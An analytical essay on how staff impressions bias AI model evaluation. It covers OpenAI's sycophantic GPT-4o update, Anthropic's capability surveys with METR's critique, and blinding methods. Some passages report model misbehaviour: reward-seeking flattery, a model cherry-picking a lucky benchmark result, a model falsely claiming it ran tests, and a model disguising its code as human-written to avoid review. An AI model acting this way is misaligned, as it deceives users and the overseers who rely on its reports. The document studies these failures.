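Researchers have begun to study which kinds of training encourage this behaviour. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes it more likely, because working out what the grader wants helps in every task, unlike a trick that suits only one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal way to measure the pressures that make traits more or less common, and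 reports tests of it on several training setups.

All of this evidence concerns training rather than vibe checks. A staff member who picks a favourite from ten finished checkpoints doesn't teach any of them to please staff. The risk would grow if the company used that person's ratings as a reward in training, because the model could learn what such raters like and apply it to questions they had never asked. A finished model that had already learned to please graders might also treat a staff tester as a grader, but nobody appears to have tested this.

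### Does a better personality make a model feel smarter?

In the example with ten checkpoints, testers added points for humour to an overall rating. Testers may also do this when they try to judge only intelligence. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis conjectured that vibe checks of how smart a model feels are "easily gameable" by giving the model a better personality. Ruthenis guessed that this mostly explained why people were so fond of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

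The post also gives a personal example, which Willison (2025) reposted. Ruthenis at first enjoyed the summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, because they seemed intelligent and dense with information. Ruthenis later decided that most of the content was poor, and the summaries no longer made the same impression. In the formula, b was large at first and fell with experience. If that is typical, a vibe check of an hour or two would suffer more from the problem than weeks of dogfooding.

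The conjecture is plausible, but one person's change of mind is weak evidence for it. The updated Sonnet could have been both more charming and more capable, since the same training can improve both. People might also write better prompts for a model they like, because they take more trouble over a conversation they enjoy, and the model's answers would then really be better.

A company could test the conjecture with a single checkpoint. It would write two system prompts, one making the model warm and curious and the other making it polite but flat, and randomly assign each tester one of them without saying how they differed. After an afternoon of ordinary work, each tester would rate the model's intelligence. The company would also run both setups on problems with known answers, because instructions about style can affect ability, as Anthropic found when a length limit lowered Claude Code's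 score on one evaluation. If the two setups solved equally many problems but testers rated the warm one as more intelligent, that would support Ruthenis's conjecture. The company would need about 175 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

If the testers' ratings differed, it could be because warmth swayed their judgement or because it led them to write better prompts. To separate these explanations, the company could have an editor change the tone but not the content of finished answers, then ask other people to rate how intelligent the answers seemed. Those raters couldn't influence the answers, so any remaining difference would come from their judgement. Repeating the first test after several weeks would show whether the effect wears off, as it did for Ruthenis.

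### When pleasing people is part of quality

One could object that a model is supposed to please people. A beginner may keep working on a problem because the explanation is friendly, and someone who enjoys an answer may read it more carefully and notice a mistake. On this view, testers who reward a pleasant model are measuring quality and have no bias to correct.

The formula allows for this, because quality includes any good that the trait does for users, and b covers only the liking that goes beyond it. But ratings alone can't separate the two. Suppose a company's engineers rate a version half a point higher for each standard deviation of terseness. If terse answers are that much more useful to the customers, b is 0 and the engineers are right. If customers don't care either way, b is 0.5. If the customers are beginners who get stuck on terse answers, so that each standard deviation lowers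 the quality for them by 0.2 points, b must be 0.7 to produce the same ratings.

The value of b therefore depends on who will use the model as well as who tests it. If a company's customers include both beginners and experts, no single number may describe quality for all of them, because a trait that is a bias for one group may benefit the other. The company might then do better to let users set how terse the model is than to look for one right amount.

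To learn how much of a rating reflects mere liking, a company needs evidence from after the conversation, such as whether the code still worked a week later or whether users would give the same rating once they knew if the advice was correct. More user ratings would not reveal a trait that harms users but that they and staff both enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

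## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the update, but some of OpenAI's own experts felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. This is the best-documented case of a vibe check disagreeing with measured results. It also gives reason to doubt that blinding alone would make such evaluations reliable, because the experts judged the update more accurately than the users did, despite knowing far more about it.

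### Several good changes and one bad model

The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's engineers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

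To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.2 points. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 1.8 points, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would only see the frank answer score higher. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6 points, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common.

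The training used other user opinions besides thumbs ratings. OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in 2026. Versions trained heavily on such choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to another Journal article, which ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Users were apparently rewarding something other than ability in those subjects.

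The version that won the A/B test was known inside OpenAI as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check and said that HH felt off. OpenAI chose the good test results over what it called the "subjective flags" of its experts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

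### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The New York Times gave a more specific account that November, describing HH as too inclined to prolong conversations and excessive in validating users. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

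The Decoder, in a summary of the reporting, says that the team found HH too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that HH felt off, according to a member of the team. They mention the Slack channel before the launch decision but don't date it.

Both accounts could be true. Staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without raising it in the formal review, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Each side also had a reason to remember the warning differently, since a vague one makes the company look less careless and a clear one makes the staff it overruled look better. Messages from before the launch would be better evidence than either side's memory. Some may become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy in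 June 2026.

A manager can do little with a feeling that something is off, but a complaint about too much validation suggests an obvious test. Someone could have given HH and the previous version the same 50 bad business plans and counted how often each approved of them. Neither account mentions anyone doing this before the launch.

### Why the users preferred it

OpenAI has not said what people in the April A/B test saw, but complaints on its user forum give some idea of how it runs such tests. One post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes a message shown with two answers: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Which response do you prefer?" Another, *Stupid Feature*, quotes a message that asks for a preference without mentioning a new version. Neither message identifies the new answer or explains what has changed. People who only rated single answers,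 or just came back the next day, may not have known they were in a test.

Expectation bias therefore can't explain much of HH's success, and neither can carelessness. David Young reported in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* sometimes picking one of the paired answers at random because they were so awkward to read on a tablet. Random choices would have made HH's lead look smaller, because they pull the result towards a tie. If 60% of attentive users prefer one version and 30% of all users choose at random, the measured preference is 57%.

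The most likely explanation is that many users liked being praised and agreed with, whether or not they knew about the update. The A/B test was also unlikely to expose the fault, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as part of the test. A model that had learned to earn them through flattery would do well in both training and testing.

The public's strongly negative reaction is harder to explain. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys one compliment may well be tired of them by the tenth. The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users rather than a random sample, and they could read one another's posts. Some began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers to share. The backlash was therefore as open to rater contamination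 as any staff Slack channel, and it doesn't prove that most users disliked HH.

Later events suggest that many people did like this kind of model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. The A/B test may have measured what users liked quite accurately, but OpenAI made the mistake of treating that as a measure of the model's quality.

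### Why the experts came closer

The experts probably knew that HH was the new version. If the newspaper has the order of events right, they could also have known that it had already won with users. Knowing either fact should have made them judge it more kindly, so high hopes for the update probably don't explain their objection.

The experts may have done better than the users because they had a written standard. As Fortune pointed out during the backlash, the Model Spec said that the model should not be sycophantic on either subjective or objective questions. A user choosing the answer they prefer can vote for one because it compliments them, but an expert checking whether that answer follows the Model Spec has a reason to mark it down for the compliment.

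Other explanations fit just as well. The experts spent much longer with the model than someone comparing two answers, and they knew its earlier versions. They may also have been biased. The Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot and more like a warm friend, and its members might have disliked any change in tone that came from someone else's reward signal. If so, it was partly luck that the change they disliked was also harmful.

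The experts' record looks less impressive once it includes the version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG and which had been the default since late March. OpenAI said that GG's responses were more balanced than HH's, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. No published account covers what the experts thought of GG before its release. If they had approved it, they missed a milder form of the fault they noticed a month later, which is easy to do when comparing each version only with the one before.

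The experts didn't outperform a test designed to detect sycophancy, because OpenAI's release process didn't include one. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI based its decision to release the update on quantitative results, which didn't include a measure of sycophancy, although Willison (2025) took the company's description of its vibe checks as more evidence that the whole industry runs on "vibes".

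### How often is such unease right?

People know about the unease over HH because it proved justified. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's experts felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine. An article in the newsletter Interconnects describes how hard it is to work out what is wrong with a slightly odd model, and how easily testers can convince themselves that it is good or bad. It concludes that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky".

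The missing figure makes a big difference. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and the experts feel uneasy about 8 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the 90 good updates, they raise 35 alarms, and only 8 of those (23%) are right. If they feel uneasy about 5% of the good updates, 64% of their alarms are right. What happened with HH is consistent with either rate of false alarms. Even OpenAI's complete records might not be enough to estimate the rate soon, since the company made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

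A company could still sensibly act on alarms that are usually wrong. If 23% of alarms are correct, it would delay 27 good updates for every 8 bad ones it stopped. That is worthwhile if releasing a bad update does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as delaying a good one, which is probably true for a product with 500 million weekly users, many of whom ask it for personal advice. The company can also reduce the harm from false alarms by using staff unease to decide what to test next, so that a good update is delayed by a few days at most.

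### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which users could opt in to try a model before launch.

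OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of change. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users. These A/B tests counted sycophantic answers, which OpenAI had failed to do in April, instead of asking what people liked. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to satisfy that grader.

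Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer. In its announcement of the change, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI still lacked tests for related problems until October 2025, when it introduced evaluations for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for the default model from August, which OpenAI had released before these tests existed. In deliberately difficult conversations, that model avoided disallowed answers 51% of the time for emotional reliance and 27% for mental health. An updated version avoided them 98% and 93% of the time.

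Both tests then became part of the standard review, but a lower score does not necessarily stop a launch. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, although it scored slightly lower than the October version on both tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a fall from 0.986 to 0.945 for emotional reliance and from 0.944 to 0.883 for mental health. The scores were still far above those of the August model, so releasing it may have been reasonable. The card doesn't specify how large a decline would have blocked the release.

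Offline and online results disagreed again in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It launched the model and promised to investigate the disparity. Trusting the online result was more defensible than it had been in April 2025, because OpenAI was now counting bad answers rather than approval. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small trial could easily miss an increase in bad answers.

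Sycophancy in OpenAI's models has become harder to track. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 system cards include no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still run the tests without publishing the results.

There is also little sign of the opt-in alpha phase. TestingCatalog reported that a list of "Alpha models" briefly appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by mistake, but that doesn't show that ordinary users could volunteer. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). These partners could report problems that staff had missed, but they may differ from the people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

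The promise to give spot checks more weight is the hardest to verify. A system card lists test results, but an outsider can't tell from it whether an expert said the model felt off or whether anyone listened.

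## Staff opinion as evidence about dangerous capabilities

The experts at OpenAI who tried HH were judging whether a model was good enough to release. Anthropic has also asked its staff whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and in particular whether it could take over AI research from people. An AI that could do this might help build a stronger successor, which might help build the next, faster than anyone could check them for safety. A model is easier to release if staff say it can't do this, so the company's interest could bias them toward that answer, while their enthusiasm for the model could bias them the other way.

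### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards each model needs, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had previously relied on automated tests to rule this out, because a model that fails at basic research tasks can't replace a researcher. But Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. In one, it had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental harness, but only 190 times faster with the standard one.

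Since the tests could no longer show that the model fell short, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

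Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help or reporting that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

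Staff are worth asking because they see the model attempt real research, which can take weeks and depends on knowing what colleagues need. A test that reproduced this would be expensive to build. The 16 respondents noticed that the model missed the consequences of changes when no test covered them, struggled to revise its plans in light of new information, and lost track of things in large codebases. A speed-up score can't show these faults. Anthropic argued that measuring the effect on real work could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks.

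The choice of staff also matters. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so asking only them could make the model look more capable than it is. But people who have barely used a model can't know much about what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it would eventually like to ask a wider range of staff.

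In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey for this decision, but he agreed with the decision itself and thought every other company had a worse system.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the survey after Anthropic used it again in a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic gave METR the questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

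One of METR's main objections was to the available answers. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have received 16 answers of "unlikely", although a 40% chance of a dangerous capability is not reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

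METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. It worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Selective follow-up can bias the count even without pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 people believe a model meets the threshold, and that a quarter of the believers and a quarter of the doubters misread the question and give the opposite answer. Three believers and three doubters then say yes. The company talks to those six, and the three doubters correct themselves. The final count is three instead of four, because nobody talked to the believer who said no by mistake. Talking to all 16 people would have corrected that mistake too.

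One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR summarized the survey more accurately, saying that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer.

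METR rated the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had seen only summaries. It considered the coarse answers and the survey's focus on full automation more serious. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI research could speed up dramatically without the model replacing a whole researcher.

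METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Their agreement let Anthropic veto publication of the review, but Anthropic allowed METR to publish the criticism without redactions.

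The staff therefore seem to have judged Opus 4.6 correctly, and more accurately than if they had taken the automated test results at face value. But this is weak evidence that the survey works, because a survey biased towards "no" gives the right answer whenever the right answer is no. The real test would be whether staff recognised a model that did cross the threshold.

### How a survey can ask for an answer

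Anthropic's wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers before it followed up with anyone. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line described it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", the safety level for models above the threshold. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening could plausibly make people more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4, and that the label could lead them to understate what the model could do.

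People in a study often work out what the researchers want and provide it, sometimes without realising, which psychologists call a demand effect. The psychologist Martin Orne described the problem in 1962, after failing to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. In one attempt, the experimenter gave people about 2,000 sheets with 224 additions on each, took their watches and promised to return eventually. Five and a half hours later, they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They continued for hours, and many later explained that they had thought it was a test of endurance. Orne argued that people who are this cooperative will also try to produce the result they think the study needs.

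A demand effect changes what people report even if they privately think something else, whereas expectation bias can change what they sincerely believe. The two can occur together and are hard to distinguish in a survey.

Anthropic's staff may not have behaved like Orne's participants. Some of them work there because they worry about dangerous AI, and might think being helpful means raising the alarm. Knowing that the survey would affect a safety decision could also have made them answer more carefully. METR didn't think it was inappropriate to state the purpose, and rated the survey's wording as a minor issue.

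The company also had less to lose from a "yes" than it might seem. A model over the threshold needed a set standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already met, and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had decided to publish such a report anyway because it was unsure how close the model was to the threshold. A "yes" would still have meant announcing that its product could do the work of its junior researchers.

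A company could measure the effect of the wording by randomly giving half its staff a neutral version of the survey. With 16 people, however, the experiment would detect only a very large effect. If none of the eight people given one version said yes, at least five of the eight given the other would have to say yes for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Developers who felt faster

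Another serious objection METR had to the survey was that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. It knew this from its own randomised trial, published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

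Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After weeks of working both with and without access to AI on projects they knew well, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The slowdown itself is out of date, because models have improved so much since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that ten of the original developers now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, while 47 new ones seemed to be about 4% faster. Neither result was statistically significant. METR also considered them unreliable, because some developers refused to join a study that might make them work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join admitted leaving out some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thought the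 true speed-up was probably larger, since a trial will underestimate how much AI helps if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most.

In a survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with it. Respondents estimated smaller increases in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because they remembered past findings about the gap between perceived and real gains. If so, learning about the bias may help people correct for it, but METR's staff might also feel that they are expected to give modest answers.

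The 2025 trial could make Anthropic's survey look more convincing, because if people who use AI tend to overrate it, and even they think it can't replace a researcher, then it probably can't. This argument works only if enthusiasm affected the answers about the threshold more than the survey's wording and the follow-up did, and nobody has measured either. People who overestimate how much a tool helps them also may not overestimate its ability to do a colleague's job alone. A developer might exaggerate the time AI saves them and still underestimate what it could do with a better harness. METR especially doubted that staff could judge a model's upper limits when they hadn't spent much time with it.

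### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

Two months after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the results of a similar survey about Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 staff thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on the harness. Anthropic didn't follow up with anyone this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

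| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it was already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely, or gave it a 50% chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Follow-up | With those five people | None |

Publishing the original answers was an improvement, because readers could see what staff had written before anyone questioned them. But the surveys barely distinguished between two models that differed clearly on benchmarks. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6 that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public, yet 28% of the staff surveyed gave one of the two higher answers for Mythos Preview, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6. The surveys were small, and the people and the exact wording may have been different. Staff may also have become stricter about what counts as a replacement as they discovered more things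 that models couldn't do.

The survey was less important to the decision this time. Anthropic had replaced the old threshold in a new version of its policy. A model would cross the new one if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The card describes this as a qualitative judgement by one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic believed the judgement was well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders.

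Unlike a survey, one officer can allow for a researcher who always exaggerates and can ask why two teams disagree. But one person's mistakes can't be averaged out, and the officer's impressions came from colleagues who also talked to one another.

Staff opinion also helped decide how Anthropic interpreted its most objective evidence. The company combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the dates it compared. Anthropic concluded that this was not a sign of AI speeding up research, partly because the people responsible for the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public. The details were secret, though it gave outside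 reviewers more information. Researchers may understate how much AI contributed to their own discoveries, even though the developers in METR's trial overstated how much it helped with their routine work.

### Early claims that shrank

During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than they first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified, and staff had mistaken this for a discovery. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

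This is the best published example of an AI company investigating its own staff's enthusiasm for a model. The result is consistent with staff overrating a new model at first, but Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims. Some of these were bound to shrink, just as the highest-rated of ten checkpoints usually turns out to be worse than its rating. To find out whether staff were biased overall, Anthropic would also have had to look for contributions nobody had noticed, perhaps by searching the records of finished projects for ideas that came from the model.

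### What four times as productive means

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. The company said it took this figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. Estimates for Opus 4.6 had ranged from 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive.

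Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that it was impossible to know what the figure of four meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes several meanings. One is that the company would get as much done without AI if its employees did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Another is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise skip.

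An accurate answer about one kind of work can still give the wrong impression of the overall speed-up. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes that half four times as fast, the same work takes 62.5% of the time, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall. Someone who has just tried an impressive new model may think mainly about the part that got faster and answer "four". Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's speed-up, in the first and stronger sense, was about 1.55 times. In February, staff said that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in an interview that coding models produced a total speed-up of 15% to 20%.

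The difference matters because of what a true speed-up of four would imply. Greenblatt estimates the pace of AI progress with a simple formula. If employees work x times as fast and the amount of computing power for experiments stays the same, then

pace of progress = ⅔ × x^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The one-third at the end is the share of progress that comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't affect. With x at 4, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic. With x at 1.55, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

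Anthropic had estimated that the productivity figure would need to be roughly ten times higher before progress doubled. Greenblatt's formula puts the doubling at a speed-up of about 5.3. Greenblatt considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and at 0.7 a fourfold speed-up would already be enough to double the pace. If the fourfold figure was only a rough impression, Anthropic's conclusion could still be right, but the figure would be weak evidence of how close the company is to its threshold.

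This shows how the two biases can affect different questions in the same survey. Saying that a new model makes you four times as productive praises the model and has no consequences, but saying that it could replace a colleague might have some. The same person could easily exaggerate in the first answer and understate in the second, so a company can't assume that the biases cancel out.

Greenblatt wants better surveys and considers them one of the best ways to learn about models that the public can't use. Greenblatt argues that Anthropic should publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and that ideally someone outside the company should ask it. Greenblatt would also rather survey employees who have thought carefully about what the question means than an unbiased sample of all employees. This would reduce misunderstandings, but people who think a lot about AI progress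 may also have similar opinions about it.

Anthropic soon published more about the Mythos Preview survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, notes that most respondents didn't expect the model to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. They were almost evenly split on whether it could handle ambiguous week-long tasks, and more optimistic about week-long tasks with a clear scope. Asking about particular kinds of work leaves less room for people to imagine different thresholds. Anthropic had given such differences as the main explanation for the five unexpected answers about Opus 4.6.

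### Writing down the failures

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures, which outsiders can assess. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's own interface would accept two messages in a row from the same person. The model confidently gave two contradictory answers before the user told it to run a test, which took a single request. In another, the model had finished speeding up some code but then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST", although its own notes gave the stable median as about 7.58. A hopeful tester makes the same mistake by retrying a checkpoint until it succeeds and then reporting only the success.

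In June 2026, Anthropic included more such examples in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic reportedly drew on a log of the model's shortcomings across 886 uses before release. In one case, the model reported that it had tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. The card also describes four successful uses inside the company and reports benchmark trends, measures of research speed, and outside testing. Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below the level of its human engineers, and METR's tests were consistent with this.

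A log of failures has some advantages over a survey about whether a model could replace someone. Each entry describes something that happened, so a reader can check it or disagree about how serious it is. Staff write entries as they work, rather than predicting what the model might do with a better harness. Their hopes for the model also matter less when the evidence is a transcript containing the model's false report that it ran a test.

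However, a list of failures can only be evidence against a model's capability. Anthropic found the examples for Mythos Preview by searching internal reports of problems, with Claude's help, and picked ones that were representative and easy to share. Someone could compile a similar list about almost any employee. To support the conclusion that a model can't replace an entry-level researcher, the company would need to compare how often the model and new researchers fail in these ways on similar work. It would also need to check whether a better harness could prevent the failures. Anthropic says that several employees had worked full time on problems like these for months, and it doubts that better prompting or more persistent feedback would generally solve them.

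Judgements about one model can also affect judgements about the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the system card summarised the model's risks partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which Anthropic judged to be at least as capable overall. Comparing two models is easier than predicting whether a model could replace people, and benchmarks can help. But if staff had underestimated what Fable 5 could do, the comparison would carry that mistake over to Opus 5.

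## How to blind an internal comparison, and how blinding fails

A company that asks its staff which of two versions is better can reduce expectation bias by hiding which version is which. No AI company appears to have published an account of doing this in its own vibe checks, but physicists, forensic scientists and drug researchers have worked on similar problems for decades. Many of their methods would suit a vibe check. Drug researchers have found, however, that people often work out which treatment they received.

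### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace its current model with a new checkpoint, and 16 of its staff can test both. It could do the following:

1. Write down the question, the criteria and the rule for deciding before anyone tries the checkpoint. The question might be which version staff would rather use for their own coding. A team that chose its criteria afterwards could pick the ones on which its favourite did best.
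2. Run both versions through the same harness, at the same speed and under random code names. Otherwise, testers could recognise the new version by its faster replies, or prefer it because it had a better system prompt.
3. Include some sham updates, in which the supposedly new version is the old one. These show how much the ratings change when the model doesn't.
4. Have all the testers record their preferences before they discuss the versions with anyone, which prevents rater contamination.
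5. Ask testers to guess which version is new, once after the first few prompts and again at the end. Their guesses help to show whether the blinding worked.
6. Give the key to the code names to someone outside the team that made the checkpoint, so that nobody on the team can drop hints or look up the answer early.
7. Finish the analysis before opening the key. The analyst then can't treat the new version's bad ratings more sceptically than its good ones.

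Code names should differ from tester to tester. If "Maple" is the new version for one person and the old version for another, they can't pool their impressions of Maple. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, randomised the labels for every conversation in a blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. This works for short chats, but in dogfooding a code name has to last for days.

To match the two versions' speeds, the company has to slow down the faster one, so the comparison leaves out a benefit to customers. The company should therefore measure speed separately and decide in advance how much weight to give it.

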